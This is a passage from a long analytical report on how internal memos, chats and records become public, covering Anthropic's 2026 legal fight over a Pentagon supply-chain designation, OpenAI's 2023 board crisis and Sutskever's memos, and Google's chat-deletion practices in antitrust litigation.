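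This exposure helped Anthropic because outsiders could check Michael's account of a hostile supplier against Amodei's emails to him. But Amodei was negotiating with Michael and had good reason to be polite, so the emails are a poor guide to what he said to colleagues, as his memo to staff had already shown.

Officials' internal messages also became public. Someone at the State Department gave instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", adding "per POTUS", meaning on the president's orders. The government argued that its agencies had merely been choosing between software products, but Lin rejected that argument, partly because of messages like this one. Future officials may learn to put less in writing, which would make a similar case harder to prove.

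### Did the leaked memo cause the penalties?

Albergotti reported on 6 March that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until the memo leaked. According to unnamed people, the administration was furious, and the memo "egged them on" to carry out the threat of a designation. The dates make this account hard to accept as it stands.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the memo have contributed? |
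|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth threatens the designation | No. Amodei had not written it |
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the penalties | No. Amodei wrote it hours later |
| 2–3 March | Michael writes his risk analysis and Hegseth signs the determination | Only if officials had a private copy |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the letter and The Information publishes the memo | Perhaps, in a last decision to send the letter |
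| After 4 March | The talks produce no deal and the department orders Claude's removal | Yes |

Lin found no reference to the memo in the determination, and nothing in the record to suggest that officials knew of it when Hegseth signed. This is good evidence, but not proof, that they did not know. The government assembled the record, and an official who had read a forwarded copy over the weekend might not have written that down. More than 2,000 people had the memo by then, and a reporter may have asked the Pentagon about it before publication. But Hegseth had already threatened and announced the designation before Amodei wrote the memo, so his decision can be explained without it.

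Albergotti's sources were in a better position to know officials' mood than a judge reading documents, but they may also have had reasons to blame Amodei. An official could prefer a story in which Anthropic brought the penalty on itself, and someone who wanted a settlement could be angry at whoever had spoiled it. Their account fits what happened after publication much better than what happened before. Michael thought a deal was very close on Wednesday morning, but the memo came out that day and no deal followed. Lin thought the record plausibly showed that officials would have settled quietly once they had punished Anthropic in public. If so, the leak may have kept the company from escaping the penalties, though other obstacles could also have stopped the deal.

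The government later used the memo, a message from Anthropic's chief executive to his staff, as evidence against the company in court. In a declaration of 17 March, within two weeks of the leak, Michael cited The Information's article as support for the designation, although he could not have relied on the article when he wrote his analysis on 2 March.

### The three-part retaliation test

The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing people for protected speech. In California's federal courts, a company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's actions would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing that activity, and that the activity was a "substantial motivating factor" in the government's actions. The government can still win if it proves that it would have taken the same actions anyway, not just that it could have.

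On protected activity, government lawyers argued that the case was about contract terms and involved no speech. Lin disagreed. She pointed to Amodei's January essay, his interview with The New York Times and his statement of 26 February, all about the limits on government use of AI. She also counted what he had told Hegseth in person. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had warned in March that punishing someone for refusing to take part in something does not automatically punish speech, because the refusal may not be speech. But Trump had called Anthropic a "woke company" and Hegseth had complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in doing so they came close to admitting that its opinions were part of the offence.

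The government did not contest the second part, the chilling of an ordinary person.

Lin judged the officials' motive by what they had said and when. They announced the penalties the day after Amodei's public statement, before anyone had made a formal finding. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael faulted Anthropic for having "opted to publicly spat" with the department.

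The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. This argument has some force, because Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract, not press coverage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an April order in which the court also described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the determination. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The penalties also went far beyond what the department needed to change suppliers. She found that Anthropic's speech, not just its refusal, had caused them.

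### Ordinary firmness and actual silence

"A person of ordinary firmness" is a legal standard that asks whether the same penalty would deter a reasonably sturdy person from speaking. It doesn't require proof of how many memos people decided not to write. A company can pass this part of the test even if it has kept speaking, and government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic "continues to speak freely".

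The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation. According to index.vn, the court said Anthropic had not shown that the dispute had chilled its speech during the litigation. Both courts could be right, because a very large company with good lawyers may keep speaking while a smaller supplier sees what happened to that company and decides to say nothing.

A brief that 38 employees of major AI companies submitted to Lin is the closest thing to testimony about internal discussion. They wrote that the penalties threatened to "chill open deliberation" and "professional debate" among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, nine days after the press reported Amodei's insults to OpenAI's staff.

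The 38 people who filed the brief know the work well enough to judge what would make their colleagues cautious. But they were supporting one side in a lawsuit and describing a threat, and Lin's summary of the brief includes no example of a warning that someone withheld. They are also probably bolder than the average employee, since they were willing to oppose the government publicly. The brief makes a chilling effect more plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

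### Does the First Amendment protect a leaked memo?

Lin did not have to decide this, because she found no sign that the memo had influenced the designation. Older cases suggest that private speech has some protection. In *Givhan v. Western Line Consolidated School District* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a teacher did not lose her free speech rights by complaining to her principal in private. In *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987), it protected a clerk in a constable's office whose boss had learned of her hostile remark to a co-worker about President Reagan. Both were public employees, and courts weigh public employees' speech against the government's interests as an employer. The Supreme Court extended that balancing test to government contractors in 1996. Lin thought the penalties on Anthropic were too sweeping for the test to apply, but held that the company would win under it anyway.

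Much of Amodei's memo dealt with surveillance, weapons and political favour. These are plainly matters of public concern, so in principle officials could not lawfully have punished Anthropic for the memo, but this protection has large gaps in practice.

Harlow exploited one of them at the July hearing. According to Parloff's notes, he referred to a "directive within the company" that was hostile to the department's leaders, apparently meaning the memo, and argued that officials may treat speech as evidence of intent. Courts allow this in other settings. A prosecutor, for example, can use a defendant's words to prove a motive. But if the alleged danger is that a supplier dislikes the government, any rude memo is evidence of it, and using the words as evidence differs little from punishing them. Lin did not accept that criticism and distrust alone make a company an adversary.

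Motive is also hard to prove when officials are discreet. Trump and Hegseth published their reasons, but an official who reads a leaked memo and quietly chooses another supplier leaves a court very little to examine, and Lin repeated that the department may buy from whomever it likes. Even with unusually clear evidence, Anthropic waited more than five months for a final ruling, so the courts offer little reassurance to a chief executive who must decide quickly what to tell staff.

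### The appeals

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the second procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The majority held that Hegseth had acted within the statute and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

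The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The law before Lin covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 act covers sabotage by "any person", so the department had less to prove in Washington. The judges also saw the technology differently. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that in May Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. Those remarks apply to every AI company, including the ones that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Politics may have played some part, since President Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, although the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee.

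On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need for "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

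So at the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's judgment against the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors remains in force. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the request for a rehearing gives them a reason to keep waiting.

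Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If so, they have the same reason to be careful in internal writing that might leak.

### The June export controls

The government's second major action against Anthropic concerned a model's safeguards, not a leaked memo. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes how researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round those safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with the White House about something else. Officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

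The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw its models. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline and then banned foreign nationals from using the models. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic took the order as a ban on the models and withdrew both. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

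The government said it acted for national security, because users could get past the safeguards and obtain information useful in a cyberattack. Anthropic had raised this concern itself, saying that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without protection. The speed of the order is harder to explain. A person familiar with Anthropic said the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable a threat. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every leading lab's models, but the order applied only to Anthropic's. Nolan reports that the Pentagon dispute had deepened hostility to the company among Trump's technology officials. That hostility may have made them quicker to act, but it does not show that the security reason was a pretext.

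Anthropic employees' chats about the withdrawal also reached the press. The employees were reacting to the government's order, so their chats cannot have caused it. The chats show that leaks can expose what ordinary employees write during a crisis, as well as what a chief executive writes to thousands of people.

The Amazon report may matter more to people who write about safety. Researchers recorded a flaw, and within days the government forced a company to withdraw its best models. An engineer who finds the next flaw could conclude that it is safer to describe it vaguely or mention it only in conversation. But the finding also reached officials who could act on it, which is what many critics of the labs want when a model is dangerous.

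## OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and the memos sent by disappearing email

OpenAI's leaders were arguing about what officials might read long before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In October 2023 Helen Toner, one of six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, co-wrote a policy brief for CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where she worked. The brief is about costly signals, meaning statements or actions that a government or company can't back down from without harming itself. In a case study on the release of large language models, Toner and her co-authors credited Anthropic with delaying its model Claude and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

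Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a director, objected. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and he reportedly feared that regulators who saw a director criticise it would suspect deeper problems. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) attributes this account to one unnamed person. Futurism quotes an email, seen by The New York Times, in which Altman made a similar point: "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

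Altman had a reasonable case against the publication. Directors usually take their criticism to the company first, and a regulator may read more into a paragraph than its writers intended. But a regulator investigates a company to find out whether it has deeper problems. The objection is also hard to limit to published work, because the FTC can demand internal documents. A director who accepted it would have had grounds to leave the same criticism out of an email to the board.

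Toner emailed the other directors about the brief and offered to answer questions. Altman spoke to several of them separately about removing her. According to Bloomberg News' sources, he told some directors that others already agreed, and quoted Tasha McCauley, another director, as saying "Helen's obviously got to go". McCauley disputed this. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account "significantly differs" from Altman's recollection, although the same article reports that Altman later offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views. The conversations left no written record, so the directors had to compare memories.

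At this point, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, thought the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and he had at least once supported removing Toner, according to his later testimony. But within weeks he was sending her evidence against Altman.

### Memos for three readers

The directors had begun to discuss removing Altman earlier that autumn. Senior executives had complained to them about him, but employees approached the board warily because they feared what would happen if he found out, a person familiar with the directors' thinking told Bloomberg News. Altman was both their chief executive and a member of the board they were trying to inform.

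Sutskever described what he did next in a deposition on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Several departures from the board changed that. He took his concerns to the three directors who did not work at the company: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots.

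Sutskever wanted the directors to know about Altman's behaviour and thought they should dismiss him. On the first page of a 52-page memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote a second memo criticising Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a director.

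Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to the three outside directors. He testified that if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The Decoder reports that the other directors had a similar fear. The fear was sensible, because removing Altman required four of the board's six votes. Only four directors were neither Altman nor Brockman, so Altman could block his removal by winning back one of them.

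Sutskever gave a vaguer reason for using disappearing email. "I was worried that those memos will somehow leak," he said. When a lawyer asked what he thought would happen if they did, he described his worry as "a generalized concern". An expiring message gives people less time to forward it or come across it on a company system, but a reader can still photograph the screen.

Copies of both memos survived. Musk's lawyers used a copy of the one about Altman to question Sutskever, and Sutskever's own lawyers had the one about Brockman but had not handed it over. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), The New Yorker drew on memos by Sutskever and others for an April 2026 investigation of Altman that described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". There is no sign that Altman saw the memo about him before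 the board dismissed him, so the secrecy apparently held for the few weeks when Sutskever most needed it.

### Unchecked claims

At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer took Sutskever through several of his claims and asked how he knew. His answers were nearly always the same.

| Claim in the Altman memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else could have confirmed it | Did he ask them? |
|---|---|---|---|
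| Altman misled Murati about a colleague's view of the safety review for GPT-4 Turbo | Murati | Jason Kwon, the colleague | No |
| Altman lost his job running Y Combinator, a start-up investor, for similar behaviour | Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap | Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer | No |
| Stripe, a payments company, had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman | No |
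| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati criticised him | Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings | No |

None of this shows that the claims were false. Murati had worked closely with Altman and described things she said had happened to her. But she was one source, and what she said about Y Combinator and Stripe was hearsay. The directors were also about to make her interim chief executive, which was a good reason to want a second witness.

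Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to others, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether they had, and he recalled no discussion of it. He said he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now regards secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

Secrecy was only part of the problem. When the lawyer asked Sutskever why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him, not that he was afraid of alerting Altman. He also thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. But secrecy did make checking risky. If each witness had a 5% chance of telling Altman, on purpose or by accident, the chance that at least one would tell him would be about 23% with five witnesses and about 40% with ten. Directors who believed that a warning to Altman would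 end the effort had a strong reason to stop asking questions early.

The directors also gave up the most obvious check, which was to put the accusations to Altman. He might have lied, but he might also have produced a message that changed the meaning of a screenshot. They would at least have learned which claims he disputed before they had to defend them to 770 employees.

Murati has since repeated part of the story under oath. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports her testimony that Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked if she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo episode in Sutskever's memo. Her oath makes the claim considerably stronger, but she was also the memo's source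 for it, so her testimony is not independent confirmation.

### "Not consistently candid"

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. In public, the directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

Other people soon offered explanations. McCauley testified that she heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Lightcap told staff in a memo on Saturday that the cause was "a breakdown in communication". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, could only guess. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella and other executives on Sunday morning with "our best understanding of what was going on", according to a trial exhibit republished by Internal Tech Emails.

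By then the directors no longer had to hide anything from Altman, but they still gave no details. This was possibly because much of their evidence was one executive's private messages, which they had not checked, and because some staff who had confided in them feared being identified. Legal pressure may have been another reason. According to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), Toner later complained of an "intimidation" tactic by a company lawyer. Altman's offer to apologise for misrepresenting directors' views might have given the public one concrete example, but the directors worried that people would mistake this one incident for their whole case against him.

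The directors also had no one who would vouch for the evidence in front of the staff. Toner said in her deposition that Murati wasn't interested in telling her team about the part her own conversations had played. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes Toner's line from the trial that Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". OpenAI says that its senior leadership team unanimously asked for Altman's return. If that is literally true, Murati asked too. Sutskever then changed sides, so the directors had lost both the memo's author and its main source.

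*How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (OPB, 2023) reports that 702 of OpenAI's 770 employees pledged to leave unless the board restored Altman. Some former employees instead sent the directors an anonymous letter urging them to examine whether Altman was putting products and fundraising ahead of the mission. Because the letter was anonymous, it did little to help staff judge who was right.

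A fuller explanation might not have saved the board. Many employees admired Altman, and many owned equity that would have lost much of its value if the company fell apart. Being frank could also hurt the directors. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A director of a nonprofit could defend that position, since the mission was to benefit humanity and not to preserve a company, but it was a poor way to win over employees.

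Even so, the directors hurt their case considerably by staying silent. They were asking employees to accept the loss of a popular chief executive on the word of four people, two of whom most staff would rarely have met. Employees who wanted to judge the board fairly had only one vague phrase to consider.

Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Bloomberg News reports that the departing directors had pressed for D'Angelo to stay, partly because they wanted someone at the company who would remember what had happened.

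### The WilmerHale review

The settlement brought in new directors, including Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that its statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons. But it also found that the directors had acted in haste, "without a full inquiry" and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The new board declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman,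 and Altman rejoined the board.

Fortune (2024) noted at the time that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. It also leaves out whether WilmerHale believed Murati about the safety review, or whether it asked Kwon. These omissions make the sentence about product safety easy to misread. The former directors mainly accused Altman of dishonesty, and in at least one case the alleged dishonesty was about whether a model needed a safety review. False answers about safety reviews damage a board's trust, but they also prevent it from overseeing safety.

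The summary may be the only written account of the findings that WilmerHale's client had. Tech Brew, covering the New Yorker investigation in April 2026, reports that the review "didn't end up producing a written report". OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this, since it mentions a review, findings, a summary and several briefings for the special committee, but no full report. The announcement doesn't rule one out, and WilmerHale must have kept notes while reading 30,000 documents, but there is no public evidence that a full report exists.

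OpenAI has not explained why the lawyers gave oral briefings instead of a written report. Lawyers often prefer to brief a client orally because an opponent may later try to obtain a written report, and Musk had first sued OpenAI about a week before the summary appeared. That may be why they did so here, in which case they were avoiding a lasting text much as Sutskever had. The three directors who joined the board on the day OpenAI announced the results had missed the briefings. They could question Taylor, Summers and the lawyers, but without a report they could not check the conclusions against the evidence. Their successors will have to rely on older and vaguer memories.

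It is less clear how freely witnesses spoke to WilmerHale. *An OA update*, a forum post from the last days of the review, relays a claim that the investigators were not offering confidentiality and were examining only the dismissal. This is hearsay, and the official summary describes a "comprehensive review" and says many employees cooperated. If the claim is right, employees who had been afraid of Altman in October were describing him, after he had got his job back, to lawyers who could repeat what they said.

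The new board tried to make it easier to raise concerns. It set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, strengthened the conflict of interest policy and created new committees. Outsiders have had trouble finding out what resulted from these changes. In a May letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) said it understood that the new board had created an audit committee to review potential conflicts of interest, including his, but that OpenAI "did not disclose any of those details".

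### Altman's account and his critics'

Toner waited until WilmerHale had finished before giving a long interview. In May 2024 she said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. The directors had not known in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024).

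McCauley and Murati gave recorded testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Directors have a legal duty to monitor serious risks, and OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for most of their information. Murati complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also said he had undermined her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

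Altman denies that he meant to mislead anyone. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified at the trial, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He blamed misunderstandings and criticised how the board had handled his removal. In 2023, OpenAI cited his senior team's support as evidence that he was "open to different points of view". The later board's opinion also deserves some weight, because its special committee heard from investigators who had seen far more evidence than the public has. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

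The critics have the stronger evidence on one narrow point. Three former directors and a former chief technology officer all said they could not rely on Altman's word, and all four have testified under oath. Their accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati and the other directors relied partly on Sutskever. But Toner and McCauley also had their own dealings with Altman, including the dispute over the brief. It is harder to say whether this justified dismissing him. The phrase "did not mandate removal" leaves room for a reasonable board to have decided either way. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit and did not settle whether Altman had been honest with his directors.

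### Would a lasting record have helped?

An ordinary email from Sutskever to the same three directors would probably not have leaked to a journalist, because it would have had only three readers and all of them wanted secrecy. The greater danger was that a copy would reach Altman, who could then have lobbied the directors one by one, as he had over Toner's seat. Sutskever changed his mind within days of the dismissal, so Altman could plausibly have persuaded him a week earlier.

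A permanent memo would also have helped less than it seems, because the directors read the one they had and copies survived for the lawyers. They needed someone to check its contents, which meant either telling more people or hiring their own investigators. They could have put Altman on leave while an outside firm privately carried out roughly the same investigation that WilmerHale did later. The staff might still have rebelled, but the directors could have told them that an inquiry was under way and that Altman would get a hearing.

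Routine records would have been more useful, because a director can consult them without accusing anybody. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner found that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. Such approvals are easy to record and would be of little interest if leaked. If directors received a list of them every month, they could check a claim like Altman's without alerting anyone or needing an unhappy executive to risk her job by sending screenshots.

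A log of approvals would not have shown that Altman told two executives opposite things, and most of Sutskever's memo was about that sort of behaviour. Staff may also tailor their entries if they know that directors read the log. But the log could have settled the memo's most important claim about safety. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever in 2025 whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, he said he didn't know.

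## How lawsuits exposed Google's chat deletion and OpenAI's private diaries

Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Sam Altman by disappearing email, but Elon Musk's lawyers had a copy when they questioned him about it two years later. Lawsuits routinely expose internal writing like this. Google dealt with that prospect by teaching its staff, starting in 2008, to write less and to keep less of what they wrote. OpenAI's founders instead argued freely by email, and one of them, Greg Brockman, kept a private journal.

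### How a private document becomes a public exhibit

Under the standard in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, a 2003 decision about a bank's missing emails, a company must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a lawsuit, even if no one has sued yet. Its lawyers then send a *litigation hold*, a notice telling particular employees to stop deleting relevant material.

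Until that point, the company may delete documents on a schedule. *Record Retention and Preservation Measures* quotes the Supreme Court's view that such schedules are common, that companies adopt them partly to keep information from outsiders, including the government, and that managers ordinarily do nothing wrong by telling staff to follow them. So once a rival threatens to sue, a company may have to keep the same kind of chat it could lawfully have deleted the day before.

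In a lawsuit, each side sends the other written requests for categories of documents, and the lawyers negotiate whose files to search and which search terms to use. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, describes a proportionality test under which a company can object that a request would cost too much for what it might turn up. FindLaw's *Spoliation of E-Mail Evidence* warns that a court may treat an employee's email as an admission by the company, so a junior engineer's careless sentence can be used against the company.

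The company may withhold privileged documents, but it normally has to list them in a log that gives each one's date, the people involved and the general subject. The opponent can challenge an entry, and the judge may read the document privately to decide whether it is privileged.

Most documents that companies hand over never become public, because a court order usually restricts them to lawyers and a few other people. This protection weakens when someone attaches a document to a motion or shows it to a jury, since the public has a right to see most court records. A judge can also quote a sealed exhibit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted Brockman's journal in a January 2026 ruling while it was under seal, as the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) pointed out.

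Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies if a party should have kept the material, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot replace it. If the loss hurt the other side, the judge can order a remedy in proportion to the harm, such as payment of legal costs. The judge can impose the harshest penalties only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. These penalties include telling jurors to assume that the missing messages were unfavourable and deciding the whole case against the party.

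### Google's rules for writing

On 16 September 2008 Bill Coughran, a senior engineering executive at Google, and Kent Walker, its top lawyer, sent staff a memo about lawsuits and government reviews. The memo survives in an engineer's reply, Drake (2008), *Business communications in a complicated world*, which later became a trial exhibit. Coughran and Walker warned that courts might review anything employees wrote, and that opponents could take it out of context. They asked staff to think twice before writing about "hot topics", avoid legal conclusions, and wait for all the facts before commenting. They said that writing that was "sarcastic, speculative, or not fully informed" would inevitably cause problems in litigation.

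Some of this was sensible, because an engineer's guess that a contract is illegal is often wrong, and a jury may give it too much weight. But most early thinking about a risk is speculative and not fully informed. Employees who wait for all the facts will often speak up too late to influence the decision.

The memo also announced that Google's chat tool would be "off the record" by default. Employees could still save a conversation, and those under a litigation hold had to save any chat about the matter it covered. Matthew Drake replied the same day to ask how to override the default. He relied on old chats to look up decisions, links and instructions, and predicted "a huge decrease" in his productivity if he had to change the setting for every conversation.

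The default was still in place many years later. The Justice Department explained in a 2023 motion that Google deleted "history off" chats after 24 hours and generally kept "history on" chats for between 30 days and 18 months. All one-on-one chats started with history off, so employees had to remember to change the setting each time they discussed something they were legally required to keep.

Google reinforced the memo with training, including a course called "Communicate with Care". Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the federal case about Google's search business, described some of the material in his August 2024 opinion. In a 2011 presentation, Google told its search team to avoid the terms "market share" and "dominance", metaphors from war and sport, and discussions of "scale" and "network effects". Employees could do their work without boasting about crushing rivals, but scale was an engineering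 subject, because a search engine can use data from more searches to improve its results. Scale was also central to the government's case. An employee who wanted to explain why a smaller rival was struggling to catch up had to use another term or explain it aloud.

The training also encouraged employees to include lawyers in written discussions of sensitive subjects, such as the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones. Even when copying a lawyer creates no privilege, it can delay disclosure, because someone has to work out which requests for legal advice were real. According to Mehta's opinion, Google's outside lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of documents that they later decided were not privileged. The economist Benjamin Edelman has compiled court filings about Google's evidence. His *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* includes an admission by Google's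 chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about marking emails as privileged.

*How Google spent 15 years creating a culture of concealment* (2024), a New York Times investigation published in the Irish Times, draws on exhibits and testimony from three antitrust trials. It treats the chat setting, the warnings and the use of privilege as parts of one campaign. Google may have planned less than this suggests, but it cited litigation in the 2008 memo to explain the new setting, so it cannot easily argue that it was just saving storage space.

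### Three judges, one penalty

Judge James Donato was the first to rule on the deletions, in a lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had brought against Google over its app store. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* collects filings in which the plaintiffs alleged that Google staff moved sensitive conversations to chats with history off and would "chide others for honesty" in chats that Google kept. Donato held an evidentiary hearing in January 2023. In March he found that Google had left each employee to decide which chats to preserve, had not checked what they did, and had intended to keep the chats from being used in litigation. He ordered Google to pay part of the plaintiffs' legal costs.

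At the trial that December, Donato told jurors they could, but did not have to, infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic. Google objected to the instruction when it asked for a new trial, and Donato denied the request. The law firm Winston & Strawn reports that he also accused the company of "a frankly astonishing abuse of the attorney-client privilege designation".

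Mehta saw much of the same conduct but imposed no penalty. He ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search, and said he could decide this without ruling on how it had handled evidence. He still wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to keep regulators and opponents from finding a paper trail, and that it had trained its staff "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence", as Deccan Herald reports. He warned that companies that rely on employees to preserve evidence do so at their own peril.

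In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google on most of the claims in the second federal case, about its advertising technology. She also declined to impose sanctions, because the documents Google had kept were enough to prove the case, but she wrote that its treatment of chats and privilege might well deserve them.

The judges disagreed more about the remedy than about the facts. Donato had a jury, and an instruction about missing evidence can influence jurors who will never see the full record. Mehta and Brinkema decided their cases themselves, so they had no jury to instruct. But their restraint leaves a loophole. If judges punish deletion only when it might change the result, a company with plenty of other damaging documents can delete its chats without any added penalty.

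### Google's defence and its change of policy

Google has denied mishandling evidence. It mainly argued that individual employees were responsible for any failures, because its hold notices had "explicitly instructed" them about their chats, as the law firm Sidley recounts. The plaintiffs asked to see the notices. In June 2023 Mehta agreed that they were privileged but ruled that Google had waived the privilege by relying on them in its defence.

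The default setting was also easier to defend than the instruction to copy lawyers. Companies aren't expected to record conversations in the corridor, and many chats are similar. The 2008 memo told employees under a hold to keep relevant chats, and Google offered its business customers the same setting. But Google had a legal duty to keep the records the plaintiffs were asking for, and it could have switched history on for everyone under a hold instead of relying on them to remember.

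Google eventually made saving chats the default in 2023 and stopped employees under a legal hold from turning history off, according to The Irish Times. Some staff responded by starting a WhatsApp group to talk in secret, a clear case of displacement. After 15 years of warnings about written records, at least some employees tried to keep their conversations out of company records even after the rule changed.

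### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning the charity into a business. Both sides used old correspondence to explain what the founders had intended.

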